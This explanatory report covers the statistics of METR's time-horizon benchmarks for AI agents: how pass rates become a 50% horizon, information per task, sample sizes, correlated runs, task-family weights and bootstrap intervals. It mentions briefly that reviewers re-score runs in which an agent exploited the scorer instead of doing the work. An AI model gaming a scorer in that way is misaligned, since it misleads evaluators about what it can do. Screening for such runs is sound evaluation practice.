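# Sample Size and Task Duration in Time-Horizon Benchmarks for AI Agents

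## How pass rates on tasks become a time horizon

A time-horizon benchmark expresses an AI agent's ability as a length of time. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files and work through many steps on its own. Researchers give the agent a set of tasks, find out how long each one takes a skilled person, and estimate the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds on half of its attempts. That length is the agent's 50% time horizon. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025.

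In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) published the first time-horizon estimates, which ranged from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to about 110 minutes for its o3, from 2025. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months over that period. METR kept adding models to the chart until May 2026, by which time the best had horizons above ten hours. The uncertainty had also grown. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. A shortage of long tasks is the obvious possible explanation, but judging whether it is right requires some knowledge of how METR calculates the horizon.

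### From runs to pass rates

Each task consists of written instructions, a computing environment and a program that scores the result. Most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest example Kwa and colleagues give, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. Writing a script that converts data between two formats takes 56 minutes when the programmer has to infer the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom code for a graphics processor so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster.

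A long task has to be one piece of work. In the question-and-answer section of its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Those problems could be divided among a thousand people, unlike the work of debugging a complicated system where every fix exposes a new problem. To measure how long most tasks take humans, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks, it relies mainly on expert estimates.

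The agent then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR later settled on six, or roughly a thousand runs per agent. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance, such as the target score that the human participants were trying to reach. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent exploited the scorer instead of doing the work, and re-score them where needed. The result is a pass rate for each task, alongside that task's human time.

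### The success curve

Pass rates fall as human time rises, but raggedly, so METR fits a smooth curve for each agent. Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve in the logarithm of time:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, t is the task's human time, and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The fit estimates h, the 50% time horizon, and β, the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With logarithms to base 2, log h − log t is the number of doublings from the task's human time to the horizon, and β is the drop in the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), for each doubling of human time.

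Logistic regression finds the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Each task counts for less in the fit if it belongs to a large group of similar tasks.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the horizon without assuming a particular curve. It takes the agent's average success rate on tasks of human time t, assumes that this rate always falls as t grows, and defines the horizon at success level q as the human time where the rate equals q. The logistic formula is then one guess at the shape of that function. The paper writes the log-odds of success as α − β log₂ t, which is the same model with α = β log₂ h.

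For example, METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the original suite were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025).

The 50% reading is immediate. When t equals h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is 137 minutes.

At the 80% horizon, σ(x) = 0.8, so x = ln 4, or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/β doublings below the 50% horizon. GPT-5's two horizons differ by a factor of 5.5, or 2.45 doublings, so β is about 0.57. The two horizons determine the whole curve, which gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task, 26% for an eight-hour task and 11% for a 30-hour task.

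A slope near 0.6 is typical of METR's original suite. It puts the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues report. It also makes for a gentle curve. Take an agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6:

| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
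| 16 hours | 23% |

This agent's expected pass rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, from about two-thirds on two-hour tasks to nearly a quarter on sixteen-hour tasks. With only a handful of results at any one duration, the observed pass rate could differ substantially from the expected rate by chance.

The 80% horizon is calculated from the same h and β, so it is not a separate measurement. In a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa warns that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at very hard tasks, because the improvement flattens the fitted curve.

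### What the number means

The hours in a time horizon are the time a human needs for a task, used as a measure of the task's difficulty. Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work unattended for two hours, though people often read it that way. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may well finish a two-hour task in half an hour.

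The 50% pass rate at the time horizon largely reflects the mix of tasks, rather than an even chance of passing every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR's GPT-5 agent passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and got varying results on the rest. A different mix of tasks could have produced a different pass rate.

The time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's horizon applies to the sort of software work in its suite, and Kwa notes that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when METR tried the method on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. METR's human times are also closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who already knows the project.

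METR publishes each horizon with a 95% interval. To compute the interval, it repeatedly resamples its task families, tasks and runs, and refits the curve to each new sample.

### The tasks in TH1.1

METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR released a revision, TH1.1, which dropped 15 of them and added 73, for a total of 228. They come from three collections:

- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplies 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote them so that it could measure models from before 2023, which failed at nearly everything longer.
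- HCAST supplies 157 software tasks, from about a minute to about 30 hours. All the tasks that METR added for TH1.1 are from this collection.
- RE-Bench supplies 5 research problems in machine learning, each with a fixed human time of eight hours.

Nguyen and Fithian count 79 task families among the 228 tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes in METR's recalculation on the TH1 suite and 214 minutes on TH1.1. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs.

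METR counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1, up from 14 in TH1. Only 5 of TH1.1's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder. The other counts in this table come from subtraction. The last column divides each count by the width of its bucket, measured in doublings of task length, because the success curve uses that scale.

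| Human time | Tasks | Width in doublings | Tasks per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 4.9 | 13 |
| 1 minute to 8 hours | 131 | 8.9 | 15 |
| 8 to 16 hours | 26 | 1.0 | 26 |
| 16 to 30 hours | 5 | 0.9 | 6 |

The 8-to-16-hour range has more tasks than any other in the table, and the number drops sharply only above 16 hours. The count makes coverage of that range look somewhat better than it is, because the five RE-Bench tasks are all exactly eight hours long and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

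The second row, however, averages over a very wide range and may hide durations with few tasks. TH1 had such a gap between one and four hours, where the best models of 2025 had their horizons. In *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, shash42 counted only 14 tasks in that range, or seven per doubling.

### The claim and its premises

This report examines the claim that the number of tasks at each duration determines how precise a time horizon is, and that the few longest tasks determine the estimate once an agent succeeds at most of the others. The claim rests on four premises.

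1. Attempts at tasks near an agent's 50% point are the most informative about where that point lies. An agent with a horizon of ten hours will almost certainly pick out the shell script, but so will one with a horizon of five hours or twenty, and its success does little to separate these possibilities.

2. The 50% points of the strongest agents lie among the longest tasks. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview it would say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55, as Metavert recounts.

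3. The suite holds few independent tasks at those durations. TH1.1 has 31 from eight hours up and 5 from sixteen hours up, and tasks in the same family tend to come out alike, which makes the number of independent observations smaller still.

4. Little lies beyond the 50% point to bound the estimate from above. METR needs easier tasks that an agent passes and harder ones that it fails, Lee explains, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. An agent with a 16-hour horizon has less than one doubling of the suite above it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated, and its measurements page now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

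The argument depends heavily on the premise about information. If easy tasks located the 50% point as well as hard ones do, the 197 tasks under eight hours would be enough for any agent, and the shortage of longer tasks would hardly matter. The other three premises describe a particular set of tasks and the agents of early 2026, so new tasks can change them. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported.

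## How much one task tells about the 50% point

A short calculation from the logistic curve shows that attempts near the 50% point are the most informative. It assumes the slope β is known, so only the horizon h has to be estimated. The estimate is of log₂ h rather than h, so errors are measured in doublings of the horizon.

### The information in one attempt

Suppose an agent attempts one task and has probability p of succeeding. Under the logistic curve, p rises with the agent's true horizon at a rate of βp(1 − p) per doubling. The faster p rises, the more informative a success or failure is about the horizon. Random variation makes the outcome less informative, and because the outcome is either 1 or 0, its variance is p(1 − p).

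The information in the attempt is the square of the response divided by the variance:

I = (βp(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = β²p(1 − p)

Baker and Kim (2017), in *The Information Function*, credit the statistician R. A. Fisher with this sense of "information", the reciprocal of an estimate's variance. Information sums across independent attempts, so the standard error of log₂ h is roughly one over the square root of the total.

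Since β² is the same for every task the agent attempts, tasks differ only in the information weight, p(1 − p). This weight has a maximum of 0.25 at p = ½ and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A task is therefore most informative when the agent is as likely to succeed as to fail. The outcome is noisiest at that point, but p also responds most strongly to the horizon there, and the response enters the formula squared.

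For example, two agents both have a slope of 0.6, but one has an 8-hour horizon and the other has a 16-hour horizon.

| Human time of the task | Success, 8-hour horizon | Success, 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 99.90% | 99.94% |
| 1 minute | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 30 minutes | 92% | 95% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 65% |

If two agents each attempt a hundred different eight-hour tasks, the weaker one should pass about 50 and the stronger one about 65. Each score typically varies by about five in either direction by chance, so the scores will usually separate the agents. On a hundred ten-second tasks, the weaker agent has a 90% chance of a perfect score and the stronger one a 95% chance, so a perfect score does little to distinguish them. Failures on tasks far too hard for both agents are similarly uninformative.

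### How the weight falls with distance

At a slope of 0.6, a task's weight depends on its distance from the 50% point, measured in doublings. The curve is symmetric, so a task that is too hard by some number of doublings has the same weight as one that is too easy by the same number.

| Distance from the 50% point | Success if the task is shorter | Success if it is longer | Information relative to a task at the 50% point |
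|---|---|---|---|
| 0 doublings | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 92% |
| 2 | 77% | 23% | 71% |
| 4 | 92% | 8% | 31% |
| 6 | 97% | 3% | 10% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1% |

For the agent with the 8-hour horizon, a 30-minute task is four doublings below the horizon and gives 31% as much information about the 50% point as an eight-hour task, so it takes about three to match one eight-hour task. A one-minute task is 8.9 doublings below and gives 1.9% as much, so it takes 53. A ten-second task is 11.5 doublings below and gives 0.4% as much, so it takes about 250. All 66 of METR's SWAA tasks, none longer than 30 seconds, together give less information about this agent's 50% point than a single eight-hour task.

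The decline is slow at first, though. A two-hour task still provides 71% as much information as an eight-hour one, and so would a 32-hour task. A suite with too few eight-hour tasks can therefore compensate with slightly more two- or four-hour ones, at least when the slope is known. It cannot realistically do so with tasks that take minutes.

### Steep and shallow curves

The formula squares the slope, so an attempt at the 50% point gives more information when the curve is steeper. A steeper curve also brings p close to 0 or 1 sooner, so information falls faster as tasks get further from the 50% point. The next table compares information at three slopes, scaled so that a task at the 50% point on the curve with slope 0.6 counts as 1.

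| Distance from the 50% point | Slope 0.3 | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 doublings | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

On the steep curve, nearly all the information about the horizon comes from tasks within a couple of doublings of it. On the shallow curve, even a task at the horizon provides little information, and one six doublings away provides half as much.

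If a suite's tasks are spread evenly over the log scale, half of the information comes from tasks that the agent passes between 25% and 75% of the time, whatever the slope. A steeper slope narrows the range of human times that these tasks cover. At a slope of 0.6, the range extends 1.8 doublings either side of the horizon, or from about 2¼ to 28 hours for the 8-hour agent. In doublings, it is half as wide at 1.2 and twice as wide at 0.3. Total information is proportional to the slope, so a steeper curve gives more of it, provided the suite has tasks close enough to the horizon.

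Slopes do vary this much between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, fitted the same logistic model to other benchmarks and found a slope much steeper than 0.6 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. METR suspects that the hard problems there are harder in ways besides taking longer. METR excluded benchmarks from its main analysis if more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.82 at 0.6, and an attempt at the 50% point carries about a sixth of the information it would on METR's own suite.

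### How many tasks a given precision needs

Now suppose that an agent makes one attempt at each of n independent tasks, all exactly at its 50% point. Each attempt carries information β²/4, so the total is nβ²/4 and the standard error of log₂ h is:

SE = 2 / (β√n) doublings

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 6.53/√n doublings for n tasks when β = 0.6. This equals one doubling at n = 42.7, so an interval of plus or minus one doubling needs 43 tasks. An interval of plus or minus half a doubling needs four times the unrounded number, or 171 tasks.

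The pass rate gives the same answer. With 43 tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of passing, the standard error of the pass rate is 0.5/√43, or 7.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 15 points either way. At the 50% point the curve falls by β/4, or 15 points, per doubling, so a 15-point error in the pass rate is an error of one doubling in the horizon. Using the exact curve instead of its tangent gives 1.03 doublings.

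| 95% interval | For an 8-hour horizon | Tasks at slope 0.3 | Tasks at slope 0.6 | Tasks at slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ± 1 doubling | 4 to 16 hours | 171 | 43 | 11 |
| ± ½ doubling | 5.7 to 11.3 hours | 683 | 171 | 43 |
| ± ¼ doubling | 6.7 to 9.5 hours | 2,732 | 683 | 171 |

Halving the interval requires four times as many tasks, and so does halving the slope. METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, a video-understanding benchmark, shows the effect of a very shallow slope. The model scored 48.7% on the 3,000 questions, and its success rate fell by about 0.9 points for each doubling in the length of the relevant footage, which means a slope of about 0.035 near the 50% point. METR could not distinguish this slope from zero, but even if it were known exactly, 3,000 independent questions would leave an error of two doublings either way in the 50% point.

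These requirements are large compared with the number of long software tasks available. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks of one to four hours. Even if all 14 had been exactly at an agent's 50% point, they would have determined its horizon only to within 1.7 doublings. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, that is anywhere from 36 minutes to 6.7 hours.

Tasks outside the range also contribute, so a fairer calculation adds up the weights across the whole suite. The table below shows these sums for the agent with an 8-hour horizon on METR's TH1.1 suite, assuming a slope of 0.6 and tasks spread evenly within each row. The 131 tasks between one minute and eight hours are divided between the two ranges in proportion to their widths.

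| Human time | Tasks in TH1.1 | Equivalent number of tasks at the 50% point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 0.2 |
| 1 to 30 minutes | about 72 | 8 |
| 30 minutes to 8 hours | about 59 | 41 |
| 8 to 16 hours | 26 | 25 |
| 16 to 30 hours | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 228 | 78 |

The 138 tasks of up to half an hour make up 60% of the suite but supply only about a tenth of the information about the 50% point, which fits the premise. However, the tasks between half an hour and eight hours supply more than half of it, so for an agent at this level, information weights alone do not make the few longest tasks decisive. If those tasks do dominate the estimate, the cause must be something this calculation leaves out.

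### The same quantity in educational testing

Test designers have used this calculation for decades. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardised exams, models the chance that a person with a given ability answers a given question correctly. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, writes the two-parameter version as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker from stronger candidates. Put log₂ h for ability, log₂ t for difficulty and β for discrimination, and this is METR's success curve. The "item information" of a question is a²P(1 − P), the same expression as above.

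In a worked example in Baker's *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001), a question with discrimination 1.5 has an information value of 0.56 for candidates whose ability matches its difficulty, 0.34 for those one unit of ability away, and 0.02 for those three units away. With discrimination 1, the peak is only 0.25, but the value at three units is 0.05. Partchev explains that questions with high discrimination concentrate their information around their own difficulty, while those with low discrimination spread a smaller amount over a wider range.

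Guessing lowers the information further. If a candidate with no knowledge would answer Baker's first question correctly 20% of the time, the information the question gives about a candidate one unit below its difficulty drops from 0.34 to 0.14. Guessing matters little for METR's longer tasks, which an agent can hardly complete by luck, but it affects a task such as picking one file name out of four.

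Exam boards learn how hard a question is by trying it out on many candidates. METR's time-horizon benchmark instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, which is measured independently of how AI agents perform. Nguyen and Fithian therefore describe the method as item response theory with human time as an outside measurement. METR also fits one slope per agent, whereas in item response theory the slope, called discrimination, normally belongs to the question.

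The sample-size formula is an approximation for large samples. With only a handful of tasks, the true uncertainty is larger and less symmetric than the formula implies. In exam theory, Baker points out, the best-fitting ability is infinite for a candidate who gets every question right and minus infinity for one who gets every question wrong. This can happen to an agent tested on few tasks, since an agent given five independent tasks at its 50% point will pass all of them or fail all of them one time in sixteen.

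### The same quantity in bioassay

Bioassay, which measures the strength of a drug or poison by its effect on living things, faces an almost identical problem. Its standard summary is the median effective dose (ED50), the dose at which half of the subjects respond, called the LD50 when the response is death. In a time-horizon benchmark, the time a task takes a human corresponds to the dose and the agent's failure to the response, so the horizon is the agent's ED50 for task length.

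*Dose-Response Analysis Using R* distinguishes the dose at which the response is halfway between the curve's own upper and lower limits from the dose at which the probability of a response is 50%, and considers the second usually more relevant for yes-or-no responses. The 50% time horizon follows the second definition. If an agent failed a tenth of even the shortest tasks for some reason unrelated to their length, its halfway point would be at 45% success, but METR would still read the horizon at 50%.

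Bioassay also offers an explanation for the slope. The death rate climbs gradually with the dose of a poison because animals differ in their tolerance for it. Similarly, tasks that take humans the same time differ in how hard they are for an AI agent. GPT-5 tends to pass some tasks of similar length every time and fail others every time, which fits this explanation. A slope of 0.6 then mostly reflects how loosely human time predicts difficulty for the agent. Predicting difficulty better would make the curve steeper, and the same number of tasks would give a narrower interval.

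Medical researchers often need far fewer than 43 subjects. *Reduce or not reduce*, a 2026 guide to sample sizes, notes that sequential methods can estimate an ED50 with very few patients. In the up-and-down design, each patient's dose depends on how the previous patient responded, which keeps the doses close to the 50% point. *Intrathecal dexmedetomidine as an adjuvant to plain ropivacaine for spinal anesthesia*, a trial in women having caesarean sections, enrolled 30 patients per group because in simulations 20 to 40 usually gave a stable estimate.

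Thirty tasks at a slope of 0.6 would leave an error of 1.2 doublings, or more than a factor of two either way, which is too large for setting a dose. The smaller numbers work in medicine when the response sets in over a narrow range of doses. Test points are also easier to add in medicine, because a doctor can choose almost any dose, while a benchmark builder has to write each additional twelve-hour task.

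Dose experiments without observations near the 50% point can estimate it very badly. In *Laser weeding*, a study of lasers as a weedkiller for couch grass, some fitted curves gave an ED50 (the estimated 50% point) of about 1 in the experiment's units, while another, with a slope close to zero, gave 10³⁹. The study attributes the poor fits to large variation and especially to a lack of low doses, and describes observations around the ED50 as essential. It measured lost plant mass rather than a yes-or-no outcome, so the comparison is loose, but a 50% point fitted to task successes and failures can become extreme in the same way.

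### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 43 tasks assumes a correct curve, known human times, a known slope and independent tasks.

A half-life curve has also fitted METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts that Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, so its chance of success on a task of t minutes is p = 2^(−t/h), where h is its half-life. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. The half-life curve is still a useful check on the logistic results, because the rule of squared response over variance works for any curve. Under the half-life curve, the most informative task is 2.3 times as long as the horizon, rather than at the 50% point, and the agent succeeds on it only 20% of the time. Seventeen tasks at the horizon would be enough for an interval of plus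 or minus one doubling, compared with 43 under the logistic curve. A task four doublings below the horizon would carry 9% of the information of a task at the horizon, instead of 31%, so very easy tasks have low value under either curve.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the logistic shape by letting task difficulty vary flexibly with the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly with log time elsewhere. A horizon within that range is therefore harder to estimate than a slope of 0.6 implies. For the strongest agents, their curves nearly match the logistic one, so this problem mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era. They also warn that the relationship may not stay linear for tasks longer than those in the present suite.

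Human times are also uncertain, since 29% of them are expert estimates, by Nguyen and Fithian's count. Independent errors in these values partly cancel over many tasks. An error they all share, such as a tendency to overestimate long tasks, shifts the horizon by the same factor however many tasks there are.

METR estimates the slope from the same runs as the horizon, which reduces precision, especially when few tasks lie above the 50% point. Using one slope for all agents is closer to the situation assumed here, and it seems to do no harm. When Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on tasks held out of the fit, a shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. Other details of the fit also affect the horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in regularization, a penalty on extreme values of the fitted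 parameters, lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, without any new data.

Independence is the least accurate assumption. Item response theory requires that, once a person's ability is fixed, success on one question doesn't change the probability of success on another. Partchev calls this local independence. Nguyen and Fithian call the equivalent assumption for METR's runs certainly wrong, because repeated runs at one task tend to have similar results, as do runs at tasks from the same family.

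METR's intervals suggest how much the last two assumptions matter together. By the weights above, TH1.1 gives as much information about a 12-hour horizon, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, as about 71 tasks at the 50% point. With a known slope of 0.6 and independent tasks, the 95% interval should run from about 7 to 21 hours. METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as wide as the formula gives for only 12 tasks at the 50% point. METR's resampling accounts for the uncertainty added by an unknown slope and by correlated task results, but not for errors in the human times or in the shape of the curve.

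## Tasks, task families and repeated runs as sample size

TH1.1 has 228 tasks, so six runs per task give 1,368 successes and failures for each agent. If these were all independent and the slope were known, the interval around a 12-hour horizon would run from about 9½ to 15 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. It is wider partly because the slope is unknown and partly because six runs at one task carry much less information about the horizon than one run at each of six tasks.

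### Correlation between runs at one task

Repeated runs would be independent if an agent had the same chance of success on every task of a given length. In practice some two-hour tasks suit the agent and others don't, so the first run at a task is a good guide to the next five. The correlation ρ measures how good a guide it is. For tasks of similar human time, let pᵢ be the agent's chance of success on task i, and p̄ the average of these chances. Then

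ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

The numerator is the variance between tasks, and the denominator is the total variance of a single run on a randomly chosen task. ρ is 0 if the agent has the same chance of passing every task, and 1 if it always passes some tasks and always fails the others.

The effective number of runs, meaning the number of independent runs that would give the same precision as n runs at one task, is

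n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This equals n when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. For ρ between 0 and 1, it rises towards 1/ρ as n grows.

METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours give a rough estimate of ρ. GPT-5 always passed about a third of these tasks, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50% and the total variance is 0.25. Its success rates on the tasks it always passes or always fails are 0.5 from the average, a squared distance of 0.25, and its rate on the mixed tasks equals the average. The variance between tasks is therefore two-thirds of 0.25, so ρ is about 0.67.

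Six runs at one of these tasks provide about as much information as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.67), or 1.4, independent runs, and this number approaches 1.5 as more runs are added.

The estimate depends on the chances of success assumed for the unanimous and mixed tasks. A task with a 95% chance of success still passes all six runs 74% of the time, so some tasks that passed all six are probably not certain successes. If the tasks that always passed have a 95% chance of success and those that always failed have a 5% chance, ρ is 0.54 and six runs are worth 1.6 independent observations. If the unanimous tasks are certain to pass or fail and the chances on the mixed tasks range evenly from 0 to 1, ρ is 0.78 and six runs are worth 1.2.

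Across the whole suite and 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same outcome in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and the fitted curve were right. The expected figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given model, so even independent runs would usually agree. The gap is much larger near the 50% point. Six independent runs with even odds of success would all agree only 3% of the time, but GPT-5's runs agreed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

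METR's standard curve ignores the correlation between runs of the same task, but in March 2026 METR tried an alternative that set this correlation, ρ, at 0.1. Six runs of a task would then give as much information as four independent runs. A ρ of 0.1 looks too low for tasks near the horizon, since it implies that all six runs would succeed or all six would fail on only 9% of tasks at the length where the average success rate is 50%.

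### Task families

Tasks can also resemble one another. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a "crossword" family, whose tasks include creating a 3×3 puzzle and creating a 5×5 puzzle. An agent that can do one is more likely to be able to do the other, so the second result adds less information than a result from an unrelated task would.

The formula for repeated runs also applies to task families. If a family has k tasks and the pass rates of any two have correlation r, the family counts as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent tasks. With r at 0.5, two tasks count as 1.33. If ρ is 0.67, twelve runs split equally between those two tasks count as about 1.8 independent runs.

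TH1.1 has 79 task families, which range from 1 to 20 tasks. The 66 very short SWAA tasks come from five of them, which leaves roughly 74 families for the 162 longer tasks, or about two tasks per family. The average over the whole suite is about three, so it overstates the clustering for agents with horizons of hours.

To stop large families from dominating the fit, METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family's total weight is then the square root of its number of tasks, so larger families still have more weight, but less than in proportion to their size.

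| Tasks in the family | Weight of each task | Weight of the whole family | Value of r at which this is the right weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | any |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.20 |

The last column comes from setting the family's weight, √k, equal to the number of independent tasks the family is equivalent to, which gives r = 1/(√k + 1). The square-root rule therefore suits families whose tasks are moderately correlated. Tasks should have equal weight if those within a family are uncorrelated, while families should have equal weight if their tasks are perfectly correlated.

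The weights also affect what the horizon describes. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it describes performance on a randomly chosen task if tasks are weighted equally, and on a randomly chosen family if families are weighted equally. METR's rule lies between the two. METR found that dropping the family weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

METR's fit uses each task's pass rate, so it needs no correction for repeated runs. A task with twelve runs counts no more than a task with six, although its pass rate is less noisy.

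### The hierarchical bootstrap

Weights change the estimated horizon, but they don't show how uncertain it is. For that METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates the process of building a new suite by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. For TH1.1, it works like this:

1. Draw 79 families at random from the 79 in the suite, returning each one before the next draw. Some families come up two or three times, and typically about 29 don't come up at all.
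2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way, as many as the family contains.
3. For each task drawn, draw runs in the same way from the agent's recorded runs at that task.
4. Recalculate the family weights for the new sample, fit the success curve again and record the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues repeated the procedure 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded horizons is the 95% interval.

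The bootstrap draws whole families to keep correlated results together. A sample that omits a family also omits all its tasks and runs. If the bootstrap drew individual runs from a single pool of 1,368, nearly every task would appear in every sample, and the interval would be far too narrow.

Most of the variation between samples comes from the first two steps. Redrawing runs has no effect on a task where every run had the same outcome, because resampling six passes always gives six passes. Drawing tasks within a family has no effect if the family contains only one task.

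The first step can considerably change how many long tasks a sample contains. Suppose each of TH1.1's five tasks of 16 hours or more belongs to a different family. A sample then contains five such tasks on average, counting repeats, but about one sample in eight has two or fewer, and about one in eight has eight or more. The fitted curve for a strong agent may differ a lot between these samples.

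### What the interval covers

The bootstrap interval covers the horizons METR might have found with a fresh set of task families, tasks and runs of the same kind. In its January 2026 release notes, METR says its intervals refer to "an entirely new set of tasks". METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results, and believes it often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

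The change from TH1 to TH1.1 offers a partial test. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and its release notes compare the old and new figures for seven of them. Six of the seven new horizons fell inside the old intervals. The exception was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon dropped from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, just below the old lower limit of 4.0. This is an easy test, though, because 155 of the 228 tasks were in both suites, some in revised form.

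The horizon estimates fell for the two versions of GPT-4 and rose for the five newer models. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The bootstrap assumes that new tasks would come from the same population as the old ones, so its intervals don't account for this kind of shift.

Several other errors lie outside the interval:

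- **Human times.** Every sample uses the same recorded or estimated time for a given task, so a task whose true length is four hours but which METR lists as eight stays at eight throughout.
- **The curve.** Every sample gets a logistic fit, so the interval shows how much the fitted curve moves but not whether another shape would be better. When METR tried other reasonable methods of analysis, the results generally stayed within its intervals.
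- **Missing kinds of task.** The bootstrap can only repeat or omit tasks that the suite already contains. No sample includes a 40-hour task, or one that requires work with other people.
- **Similarities between families.** The bootstrap treats families as independent. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than Claude Opus 4.5 on four RE-Bench tasks, each with its own family name in METR's data. All are optimisation problems, a type of work at which METR thinks the newer model is especially good.
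- **The software around the model.** Every run for an agent normally uses one setup, so the interval doesn't show how the horizon would change with different tools or prompts.

Repeating the existing tasks would not correct any of these errors. Adding tasks would reduce the effect of independent mistakes in human times, but it would help with missing kinds of work only if the new tasks included that work.

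### Rerunning the same suite

If METR tested the same agent again on the same tasks, we should expect the results to vary much less than the width of its published interval, because task difficulty would stay the same and only the outcomes of individual runs would change. METR acknowledges that its intervals overestimate this variation because they also allow for a different selection of task families and tasks.

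METR did something close to such a rerun when it changed its testing software. It tested five models on the TH1 tasks with both its own platform, Vivaria, and Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The table gives the results in doublings.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect | Difference in doublings | Width of the Vivaria interval in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
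| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 0.1 | 1.7 |
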